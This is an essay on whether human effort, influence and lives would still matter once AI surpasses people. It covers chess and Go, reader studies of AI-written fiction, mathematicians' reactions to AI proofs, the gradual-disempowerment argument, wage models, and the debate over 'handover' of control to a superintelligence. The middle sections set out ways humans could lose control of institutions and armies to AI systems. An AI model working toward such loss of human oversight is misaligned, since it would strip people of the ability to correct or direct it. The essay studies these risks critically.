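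Showing a chess program's estimate during a game between people helps beginners follow it. They can't see that the champion is about to blunder until the estimate drops, and then the next two minutes are very exciting. There would be little suspense if the player were another program that was bound to find the right move. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion who is now Turlov's deputy, says that even casual fans "want to know who the best is", meaning the best person.

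### Go

Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, wanted to be the best, and being the best human was not enough for him. AlphaGo beat him four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, at thirty-six, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an opponent that nobody could defeat.

Most of his colleagues kept playing, and their play improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examines more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Using 58 billion simulated game patterns, the researchers compared the estimated chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. If a player's move left her with a 47% chance and the program's move would have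 left her with 50%, her move was three percentage points worse. They found that professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Professionals also made more moves that had not appeared before in the recorded games, and such moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

Some of those new moves probably came from the programs, since professionals study with them. The measure also favours anyone who plays like a program, because a program scores the moves. Shin and colleagues write only that the programs "may have prompted" players to break with tradition. But the result counts against the idea that people stop trying when they can't win. Young professionals in 2021 knew as well as Lee did that they would never beat the machine, and they had apparently decided to learn from it. The study's data end that year, so they can't show whether players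 kept finding new ideas or settled into a new orthodoxy.

### Fiction without names

Chess has rules to keep machines out of human tournaments, but readers often can't tell whether a person wrote a story. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested which passages readers choose when they don't know who wrote them. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of a celebrated author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. They gave three AI models the same instructions, including twenty samples of the author's work. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage and chose the one they thought was better written or, in a separate task, the one that sounded more like the author.

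The 28 writers also judged the passages, though never their own, and at first they strongly preferred the human work. A group of 516 general readers with college degrees somewhat preferred the AI's writing. The researchers then trained separate versions of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors. After this training, the writers preferred the AI passages, with an estimated 58% chance of choosing them for quality and 74% for style. For general readers, the chances were 70% and 80%.

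The paper gives its main results as odds ratios, which make these preferences look larger than they are. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p/(1 − p) and the odds of choosing the human passage are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

(p/(1 − p))².

If readers choose the AI 80% of the time, the ratio is 4², or 16. The ratio of 16.65 for general readers judging style means they chose the AI about four times out of five. The experts' ratio of 1.87 for quality is a fairly narrow win for the AI.

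The task also suited the machine. Each trained version had learned from everything published by the author it was imitating, and the human writers were not asked to write in their own styles. The program that composed a convincing Chopin mazurka was also imitating someone else's style. The result is still impressive for models from 2024 and discouraging for the writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

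Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer trust their own judgement of good writing. Some decided that the point of writing was the process and the writer's intentions more than the quality of the text. While only people could write well, a writer who cared about both had no reason to ask which mattered more to her, so these writers had not necessarily changed their standards to suit the result, though a sceptic could say they had.

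### What a name adds

Readers may prefer a machine's text and still want a person to have written what they read. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured these two preferences separately using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a quarrel on a bus in ninety-nine styles. GPT-4 retold the story in thirty of those styles, and 556 people judged whether its version or Queneau's fitted each style better. They chose the AI's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the researchers secretly swapped the labels, presenting the AI's version as human.

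The text alone gave the AI a small lead. The labels moved people's choices by six to eight percentage points in either direction, enough to cancel that lead. The label on the human version named Queneau, so part of the effect may be respect for a famous writer. The researchers repeated the test with plainer labels, but only on AI models.

Thirteen AI models had also judged the original passages, and their bias towards the human label was two and a half times as strong as people's. The models may have learned from human writing that "machine-made" is usually an insult, since they presumably have no desire to hear from another person. Some of the people in the experiment may have had no deeper reason for their bias than that association.

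A larger project found a smaller effect. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments that Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers rated creative writing 6.2% lower on average when they learned that AI had written it or helped write it. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty, including changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and calling the work a collaboration. Their paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, attributes the penalty to readers finding the work less authentic.

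Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author, but their experiment was too small to detect one of this size. They showed 254 Americans a very short story written by an AI model, with a human's name, the model's name or no name on it. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human name and 4.52 with the AI's, a difference of about 4%. Stories with no name scored lowest, at 4.37, which a simple dislike of AI wouldn't explain.

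The names did greatly affect how much work readers thought had gone into the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes for a human author and 6 minutes for an AI. Readers who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more, although they may have guessed longer because they liked it. Mourners may likewise hear the daughter's speech differently if they think she sat up half the night writing it.

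So people do care who wrote something, even a 200-word story by a stranger, but not very much. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that training a model on an author's books and generating 100,000 words of raw text costs about $81, while one of their writers would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Somebody would still have to edit the machine's text into a novel, but a reader who enjoys a thriller 6% less because a machine wrote it may well buy it at a fifth of the price. She might feel differently about a memoir of a child's illness or a letter from her sister, and these experiments didn't test anything like that.

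### Mathematicians since September

Mathematicians have had only a few months to get used to the proofs of autumn 2026. Soon after the first proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him and describes a talk given in Berkeley that week by Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left his university for an AI company. Ono told about 150 students and academics that they might be graduating into a profession that "might not even exist". They were angry and interrupted every slide with questions.

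Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have since surveyed people at the start of their careers. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a report in the Chinese press, 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly sixty universities replied, before the Riemann proof was announced. Nearly 70% had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation for research.

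It is too early to call this "what a dying field looks like", as Romero (2026) does in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. Someone whose chance of staying had fallen from 90% to 80% would count among the 70%. The survey also began as a questionnaire within one department, for a letter about the trouble AI was causing, and people troubled by AI are more likely to answer such a questionnaire.

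It is also unclear how much these young mathematicians have lost interest in mathematics and how much they have lost hope of being paid for it. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty finding an academic post. DeepTech adds that more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it. Yet over 60% paid for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on it, mostly because they feared falling behind in publishing. A student can love number theory and still leave because she needs a salary. But the loss of motivation suggests that money isn't the whole problem, and that some of them feel as Lee Sedol did.

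Older mathematicians have tended to emphasize the pleasure of the work. *Math after AI*, an August 2026 essay, argues that nobody would stay in the profession without finding the process satisfying. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that several people at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July argued that AI doesn't change why anyone would want to do mathematics. Both arguments date from before September, and they are easier to make with a permanent job.

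Dana Moshkovitz's reaction to an AI proof in October is better evidence. She had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a slightly better approximate solution is very hard to find. Then OpenAI's model proved it. Her husband, Aaronson, writes on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that their nine-year-old son told her she had got "cooked". That night she texted Aaronson about the proof. She found it horribly written and full of "alien craziness", and asked another AI model to piece together claims scattered across the paper. She also still suspected that there was a more natural proof. She would have had no reason to look for one if she had cared only about being needed.

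Others wished the machines had left the problems alone. The Association for Human Mathematics, which condemned OpenAI's October release, complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested proofs of all those strange identities. The comparison is fair if the purpose of mathematics is to find out what is true. But people who want to solve a problem themselves have a reason to mind being given the answer, as they would halfway through a crossword. Unlike crossword answers, theorems can be useful to other people, and Aaronson expects some of the new results to have practical value once people understand the ideas in them.

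In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates wonders whether the proof is mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee that many experts at first took for a mistake. But Go players could start a new game afterwards, whereas nobody can now be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians may run out of famous questions that people have wanted to answer for a century, though they won't run out of questions altogether.

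Several mathematicians want to change what their profession rewards. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Tao's argument that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result, checking it and finding the right proof to replace the first one. Moshkovitz had begun doing this within a day. This change may not protect jobs for long, since AI systems already help to write the explanations. But they can't understand a result for a student, and a university that paid people to understand mathematics and teach it would still have a use for mathematicians.

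David Bessis, who gave up mathematical research more than fifteen years ago, is less sure that the old profession can adapt. In April he had imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls telling an audience in Paris on 18 November that "something huge" was over, though not the whole game. The real proof appeared two days later and was more than eight times as long as he had imagined. He sympathizes with the young mathematicians joining AI companies and says he would probably do the same in their place. They are leaving the universities but still care about mathematics, and some are helping to automate it.

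### Why games are an easy case

Chess is the most encouraging of the four fields, but its circumstances are unusual. People still compete without machines in tournaments because organizers ban computer help and expel players who cheat. The ban works because spectators want a contest between people. A similar ban might not work in medicine, where patients mostly want to recover.

In most paid work, as in medicine, customers mainly want the result. Observatories and aircraft companies once employed rooms full of people, many of them extremely skilled, to do calculations. Electronic computers ended that occupation within about a generation. A few people still compete at mental arithmetic, but hardly anyone watches. Chess and Go are unrepresentative test cases because they were already spectator sports and so had an audience to keep.

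That audience could also shrink, since Chess.com's eightfold growth in membership over six years came partly from a pandemic and a television series. Readers' preference for human authors could also fade. Berg and his colleagues leave open whether the penalty they measured will last, shrink or reverse as people get used to AI writing. Their participants grew up when every story had a human author, but some small children now hear bedtime stories from chatbots and may come to find a preference for human authors old-fashioned.

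Chess programs have competed with human players only at chess itself. The best program can't lose its nerve or tease an opponent at a press conference, so spectators who ignore it miss only better moves, which most of them couldn't recognize. A superintelligence could offer them better entertainment, perhaps by inventing champions whose rivalries were more gripping than any real ones. Nobody knows how many spectators would still choose to watch humans.

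Human chess also depends on money from the rest of the economy. The Geneva match carried the name of Salesforce, a software company, and Turlov is a billionaire entrepreneur. Most amateurs who play on their phones have jobs, or parents with jobs. If machines did all the work, people might have much more time for chess, but whether they could afford a phone to play on would depend on who owned the machines.

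## Whether human wishes would still shape what happens

People keep the machines they own only as long as courts, police forces and governments enforce their ownership, and so far people have run these institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their influence over all of them without any AI seizing it. If they are right, the influence claim, that human wishes would no longer affect what happens, could come true even without a singularity.

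### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though far from all. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. But the institutions also can't run without people, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this matters more. A king who let all his farmers starve would soon go hungry, even if the farmers had no vote. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

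In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and wages have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century. A bakery makes the bread its customers like because they have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers. Even an employer who was fond of his staff would have to replace them if his rivals had halved their costs. Some of the damage would come before AI took over the work. A student who expects AI to take over accountancy in five years won't spend four years learning it, and the resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to buy the AI.

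People could lose influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment: people live well while a growing part of the economy serves purposes other than theirs. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy, even if films and conversation cost almost nothing.

In the argument about culture, customs and ideas compete to spread. A custom that ruined its community usually disappeared with it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, mentions the Cathars, a medieval sect that he describes as opposed to violence and sex. A crusade also contributed to their disappearance. If AI systems passed ideas to one another, an idea that harmed people could survive without them. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's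 Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney's personality did spread through machines, but it began to spread because people found it fascinating.

Conti points out that governments grant rights partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues add that the people who carry out a government's orders can disobey. A policeman may refuse to fire on a crowd that might include his cousin, but a robot would not have that reason to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that AI systems would draft and interpret laws until nobody could understand the laws without an AI's help.

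Duvenaud says in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He would be less afraid of a machine government that depended on people than of a human dictator who didn't. Being needed does protect people from extermination, but it guarantees less than he suggests. Slave owners refused to free their slaves because they needed them. Being needed led to freedom mainly where people could also withhold their work or where, as Duvenaud says of the modern West, free people turned out to be more productive.

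The last part of the argument is that using one institution to repair another might fail. For example, a government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for food on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue. The companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax and persuading voters to oppose it. The government could restrict that persuasion, but only by gaining more control over what voters hear.

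### How wages could hold while labour's share disappears

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models the economic part and is more optimistic about wages than Kulveit and colleagues. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He even assumes that a machine therapist could make up for its lack of human touch with enough extra computing.

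Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can grow indefinitely only if people or machines do ever more of it or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and customer support as examples, and thinks academic economics might be one too.

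In the model, machines end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that people kept all the farming for themselves and left house-building to machines. The number of machines would grow and the number of farmers wouldn't, so there would be more and more houses and no more food. The price of food would rise until it paid to put machines in the fields. Some people might go on farming beside them, but the machines would now limit what a farmer could earn. Her wage would settle at

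W = A × C,

where C is the computing power needed to replace her at whichever of her tasks is hardest to replace, and A is what a unit of computing power earns. If she asked for more, her employer would rent a machine. If he offered less, somebody else would hire her and free a machine for other work. People in supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than this, because otherwise it would be worth automating their jobs too.

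In a hypothetical town, 100 workers each earn $50,000 a year, which is also the price of renting enough computing power to replace one of them. Together they earn $5 million. When the town's machines can do as much as another 100 people, its output is $10 million and the workers receive half. When the machines can do as much as 9,900 people, output is $500 million. The workers still earn $5 million, but that is now 1% of the total.

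For the world as a whole, labour's share of income can't exceed

H / (Q + H),

where H is the computing power equivalent to all human work and Q is the machines' computing power. Restrepo puts one person's work at somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the low end, eight billion people are worth 8 × 10²⁴. If machines supplied 10²⁷, the human share would be 8 × 10²⁴ divided by 1.008 × 10²⁷, or about 0.8%.

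These numbers are only illustrative. Machines would need about a million times Restrepo's figure for present computing power, which comes from a source dated 2023. If a person's work is worth 10¹⁸ operations a second, the same 10²⁷ would leave people with a share of up to 89%, and machines would need about 8 × 10²⁹ before that share fell below 1%. If computing power doubled every year, this thousandfold difference would delay the result by only ten years.

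Restrepo also argues that wages as a whole wouldn't fall below their level before AI. Workers could always move together to a valley without AI and produce what they used to, so employers in a competitive market would have to pay them at least as much to stay. When he lets AI do science as well, his equations imply that wages would rise as technology improved, though more slowly than output.

The valley would need land and energy, however, and the argument fails if machines have made those expensive. Restrepo replies that people own the land too, so their wages and rents together would still rise. But the rents would go to landowners, and tenants could still end up worse off. Total income can also grow while the wages of some workers, such as translators, collapse.

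The model's most doubtful assumption is that enough computing can replace anybody. No amount of computing could stand in for a daughter's promise to her widowed mother at a funeral. If people kept spending a steady fraction of their growing incomes on human company, care and performance, labour's share of income wouldn't fall to zero. But workers would then depend on the tastes of whoever owned the machines.

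The small share matters more to the influence claim than the steady wage does. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half the world's workers went on strike today. With the machines at 10²⁷ and people at the low estimate, the same strike would cut output by about 0.4%. He concludes that "we would not be missed".

### Whether trade would keep people employed

Economists have an old reason to expect that people would still find work. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss Restrepo's paper by comparing AI and people to people and ants. Even an AI as far above people as people are above ants couldn't do everything at once, so it might gain by trading with people.

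Under the principle of comparative advantage, hiring a person can be profitable even for work a machine does better. Suppose a machine can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, and can also do in one hour the bookkeeping that would take a person ten. The machine is better at both jobs, but each hour it spends on bookkeeping costs its owner $1,000 in lost earnings. The owner therefore gains by paying a person any amount under $1,000 for the ten hours of bookkeeping.

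Duvenaud accepts the principle but doubts that it would hold once employers count the cost of dealing with people. If checking the man's figures and correcting his mistakes cost $1,200, the owner would turn him down even if he worked for nothing. Duvenaud points out that hardly anyone wants to employ twelve-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour, and that the law forbids it anyway. He expects companies run at machine speed to be similarly reluctant to hire adults.

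So the argument works only if machine time stays valuable, people remain easy to deal with, and the resulting wage covers food and a home. Restrepo's model gives a reason to expect machine time to stay valuable, but it leaves out the trouble of managing people. Even a man who kept the bookkeeping job would have little power in it, because the most his employer could lose if he left is one hour of a machine's time.

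### Owning the machines

In the town of 100 workers, the other 99% of the income goes to whoever owns the machines. If the workers owned the machines, they would be rich and could direct most of the town's spending. Restrepo mentions two ways to arrange something like this. One is a universal income, and the other is to treat computing power as a public resource, as some countries treat their oil.

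Duvenaud thinks such ownership would be a good idea but fragile. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He sees something similar in AI. At the time of his 2025 interview, an ordinary saver who expected AI to be the next big thing couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or xAI because both were private.

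He worries more about a later stage, when the machine economy has grown so large that land or energy is scarce. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land and taking no part in the economy. The same acre could support millions of digital minds, so the government begins to see the family as wasteful. He says people already accept a mild version of this reasoning when they defend property taxes for pushing old couples out of houses that have become too big for them.

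His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people would surely have agreed by then to keep part of the Earth, a tiny concession for machines that could use the rest of the solar system. Duvenaud asked who would make the agreement. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. The monkeys may be safe if a single city government decides to protect the forest, but if every new household decides for itself, somebody will eventually want the last few trees. He conceded that he has no "slam-dunk story" about how people would lose even a small income from property.

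The example of the aristocrats supports his doubts about influence better than his doubts about survival. They lost control of the country over a century or more, but several of the families still have their estates.

Others would protect human property by letting AI systems own property too. *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs with property of their own would have a reason to defend the law, since whoever took the humans' property might take theirs next. *AI Rights for Human Safety* similarly regards giving AIs basic private-law rights as the foundation for any wider law governing them. This would work if the AIs expected an attack on human property to spread. Owners haven't always expected that. In the 1530s Henry VIII seized the English monasteries and sold much of their land to gentlemen who didn't think their own estates were in danger.

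Ownership would therefore have to be widespread before wages lost their importance, and someone would have to keep enforcing the property rights of people who had nothing else to offer.

### Laws and votes

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly anyone opposing it. He argues that the feedback loops in their account all make matters worse, whereas real people organize, resist and change their minds. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could cause an upheaval before AI is able to do those jobs. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity, and thinks some of the most serious disruption might come from it, as well as from AI itself.

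This is a good objection to the idea that disempowerment would be smooth or that nobody could stop it, but people who fight can still lose. Duvenaud expects plenty of protest. People who lived on government payments would have the time and motive to campaign for more money, and he thinks governments would be tempted to restrict them. He recalls the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital during the pandemic to oppose a vaccine rule and sat there honking for weeks. In future, he says, nobody will have a big truck. The police eventually cleared the streets despite the trucks, but with a good deal of trouble.

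Elections depend on the same kind of power. A president who loses and refuses to leave needs officials to keep working, soldiers to obey him and taxpayers to pay, and any of them may refuse. Duvenaud observes that if someone declared himself president on the radio today, people could call soldiers they knew and ask about it. With a robot army, they would have to find out who had the administrator's password. For election results to remain binding, the machines would have to obey the law even when the person commanding them ordered otherwise, and citizens would need some way to check that they did.

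Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the units of text that AI models process, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most citizens there live fairly comfortably, though they can't vote their rulers out. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia with Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has shared the proceeds widely. Norway shows that a government can gain a large income from oil without turning against its citizens. But the Norwegian government also taxes its citizens' wages and needs them as nurses, engineers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show how a government would treat people it didn't need.

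*Position* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI while they still have a reason to care what citizens think. Kulveit and colleagues also favor such taxes, along with rules that keep people in charge of important decisions, but they expect these measures to help only temporarily. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will work to get around it, and a country that follows it alone may fall behind others.

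### AI that does what people want

Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even if the machines are obedient. For example, perfectly loyal AIs might correctly advise two rival shopkeepers to dismiss their assistants, each because the other has done so.

Duvenaud nevertheless calls loyal AI the biggest reason for hope. It could warn people that they were losing influence, explain which laws would help, and bargain for them faster than they could themselves. But he worries that people often see a disaster coming and can't agree to prevent it, as before the First World War, and that governments may not let citizens have AI that is wholly on their side. Hardly anyone wants an AI that helps to build bombs, but a government that can forbid this may also be able to forbid help with organizing an effective protest. Citizens would then have only restricted versions while the government kept the full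 one.

Wiblin suggested an answer to the first doubt, which is that rival countries might jointly build an AI, inspect it until they were all satisfied, and have it enforce their agreement. Nobody has done this, but if it worked, it would allow many bargains that now fail because neither side trusts the other. The second doubt is harder to answer because it is about power rather than what the technology can do. Citizens would need AI roughly as capable as the government's and a legal right to use it against the government.

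AI may also help form the wishes it serves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose work reflects values that people alone wouldn't have chosen. If such teams are more efficient, they will do more and more of the important work. Individual wishes can change too. A man might ask an AI which candidate to support and believe a month later that he had always preferred her. The AI would then be serving a wish it had helped create.

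### Being provided for and deciding

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects even to a future in which a superintelligence looks after everyone wisely and kindly. She reports that many people in San Francisco call this future "handover" and regard it as one of the better outcomes. People would be the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization they no longer controlled. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity agreed to it. A man who builds AI at one of the big companies told her that he would prefer a different outcome but saw no other possibility once superintelligence existed.

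In Teslo's reading, the essayist Scott Alexander would go further and let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever be satisfied of that.

It isn't clear how common this view is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for three weeks, that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support handover. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since rejected the idea, but Williams thinks his writing can reasonably be read as supporting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, believes that most AI companies know handover is unwanted but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative is worse except not building superintelligence.

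In a conversation published by Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein defends handover on its merits. He argues that leaving the most important decisions to AI is the most likely way to reach a great future, because permanently locking in today's human values would be a catastrophe. The conversation also covers whether people should be able to take back control, the question Teslo's objection depends on.

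An old man may sign a power of attorney so that his daughter can manage his money. She may do it much better than he did, but he can cancel the arrangement as long as his mind is sound. If a court makes her his guardian instead, he can't dismiss her, even if he eats just as well and she asks him every morning what he would like to do.

His wishes affect what happens in both cases. A benevolent AI that listened to people would also make the influence claim false as it stands, since human wishes might shape almost everything it did. But they would do so only because the AI chose to take notice of them, as the guardian does. Teslo wants people to be able to decide, so their choice would have to count even when the AI thought it foolish.

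*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. People might remain numerous and prosperous but lose their influence, and the loss would be permanent only if they also had no realistic way to regain it. A right to take back control might not be enough. If AI had run the electricity grid for fifty years, there might be no engineer who could take over, and dismissing the AI would endanger the people who relied on the grid.

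Duvenaud's view falls somewhere between Teslo's and Alexander's. He expects that even in a good future people would hand over most decisions, and he would be content if they approved of the results whenever the AI asked them. That would satisfy Teslo only if people could also refuse, and if the AI hadn't taught them to approve.

### Influence before a singularity

Nearly every safeguard in these arguments is easier to set up while people are still needed. Governments still rely largely on taxes from people's work, armies still consist mostly of soldiers, and AI companies need permits, electricity, customers and staff. Duvenaud says people now have a great deal of influence but are bad at coordinating. He expects coordination to improve while human influence declines, but doesn't know whether it will improve in time. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* lists the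 steps he would take in the meantime: tracking how much influence AI has, regulating AI, making it easier for people to organize, and learning how to steer a civilization.

The last of these is more of a research programme than a step. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, though they think people can still intervene. Influence is also very unevenly spread. A legislator or an engineer at an AI company has far more than a bus driver, who may have only a vote, a union and the option to strike.

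People alive now may have more say over the distant future than anyone who comes after them because, as Vinge wrote, people would set the conditions in which the transition began. For example, a legislature that wanted military robots to refuse unlawful orders could require it today, while it still has human soldiers to enforce the rule. That might be much harder once robots had replaced those soldiers.

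## Whether greater minds would make human lives matter less

Even if people lost all their influence to machines, the claim that human lives would matter less would need a separate argument. The usual argument is that a human life seems too small to count for much beside minds so much greater than ours. People have long compared themselves with the size and age of the universe in the same way, and philosophers have examined that comparison closely.

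### Small, brief and unimportant

In *The Absurd* (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel agrees that life is absurd, but thinks people usually give bad reasons for saying so. One such reason is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that, by the same reasoning, nothing that happens in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then.

His reply also applies to a mind that is far from ours in ability rather than in time. Suppose a superintelligence is indifferent to a woman's wedding, and she is equally indifferent to its projects. Anyone who concludes from this that only the wedding is unimportant has already assumed that the greater mind's concerns count for more.

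Nagel argues that people's small size and short lives do not make human life absurd. If a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd, and people would be no less absurd if they were large enough to fill the universe. Some actions also make sense without any further purpose, such as taking aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from putting his hand on a hot stove. Both would make just as much sense in a world with superintelligence, which fits Chapman's view that meaning exists in the here and now.

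Nagel thinks the absurdity comes from taking our lives seriously while being able to step back and doubt everything we are serious about. A mouse works hard to stay alive, but its life isn't absurd, because it can't see that it is only a mouse. A superintelligence with aims of its own could presumably step back at least as far as people can, and would find it just as hard to justify those aims without relying on them. It might still discover that some human concerns are petty, as a wise friend could have told Saint-Simon about the magistrates' hats, but those concerns would have been petty already.

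Some people look for significance in serving something greater than themselves. Nagel imagines learning that other creatures had bred humans for their meat. Serving as their food wouldn't give our lives meaning, because we wouldn't know whether their lives had any significance, and because our importance to them wouldn't make our lives meaningful to us. Robert Nozick later made a similar point about feeding travellers from another galaxy. If being useful to a greater being can't give a life meaning, then a life doesn't lose meaning when it stops being useful to one. Someone who helps build a superintelligence may find the work meaningful, but that is because they care about the project.

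The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey replied to people who felt humble before the heavens that the stars may be large, but they "cannot think or love". That is a good reason not to feel humble before the stars, but a superintelligence can think by definition, and perhaps it could love.

### Worth and share of worth

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the Oxford philosopher Kahane (2013) explains what difference it would make if something else in the universe could think and love. He distinguishes a thing's value from its significance, which is how much attention it deserves beside everything else of value. A pain is equally bad in a small universe and an infinite one, but its significance can change. A tragedy that fills several pages of the *Didcot Gazette* might get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England. After a week among wounded soldiers,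 the poet Walt Whitman wrote to his mother that "nothing we call trouble seems worth talking about".

Kahane argues that the size of the universe doesn't make us insignificant, because nearly all of it is empty. Someone in agony alone in a vast hall deserves as much attention as someone in agony alone in a closet. If there is no life elsewhere, humans may be the most significant thing in the cosmos. Life elsewhere could change this, and Kahane thinks it would be worse if our greatest achievements looked unimpressive next to those of "numerous more advanced civilizations". He is writing about aliens, but superintelligences whose lives had value would have the same effect.

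A calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ people and each life is worth 1, so that each person has one part in 10¹⁰ of all the value there is. Then 10¹⁵ new minds appear, each worth 100. The total becomes

10¹⁰ × 1 + 10¹⁵ × 100 ≈ 10¹⁷,

and each person's share falls to about one part in 10¹⁷. Humanity as a whole falls from having all the value to having about one ten-millionth of it. But each human life is still worth 1.

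Population growth has already had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The world's population has roughly doubled since the mid-1970s, which halved each person's share of humanity, but a toothache hurts as much as it did then. Kahane thinks that individuals are insignificant even on Earth because there are so many of us. If so, individuals have little significance left to lose, and greater minds would mainly reduce the significance of humanity as a whole.

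The calculation also assumes that someone can count the new minds and that their lives are worth something. Counting them would be hard if they merged and copied themselves, as Vinge expected. If value requires feeling, machines that felt nothing would add nothing to the total, however clever they were. Kahane writes that even "a glimmer of snail-like sentience" would be precious in a universe otherwise without consciousness.

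Kahane does think that the existence of other intelligent life could lower one part of our value, as well as our share of total value. A broken antique statue is more valuable if few others like it exist, and in his view humans would also be more valuable if they were the only intelligent life. Greater minds would remove this extra value but leave the rest. For example, a language's last speaker may find that her knowledge becomes more precious as the other speakers die, but a broken hip would hurt her no more than it would have when there were thousands of them.

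Kahane counts the value that something brings about as well as the value it has, so on his account humanity might even gain significance by creating greater minds. That would make the generation that built them very important, but would add little to the importance of people born later. In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Kahane considers the rival view that nothing is important without enough causal impact. On this view, people who lost their influence would also lose their importance. He argues that importance doesn't require causal impact. A prisoner in solitary confinement affects almost nothing, yet it matters a great deal whether his guards beat him.

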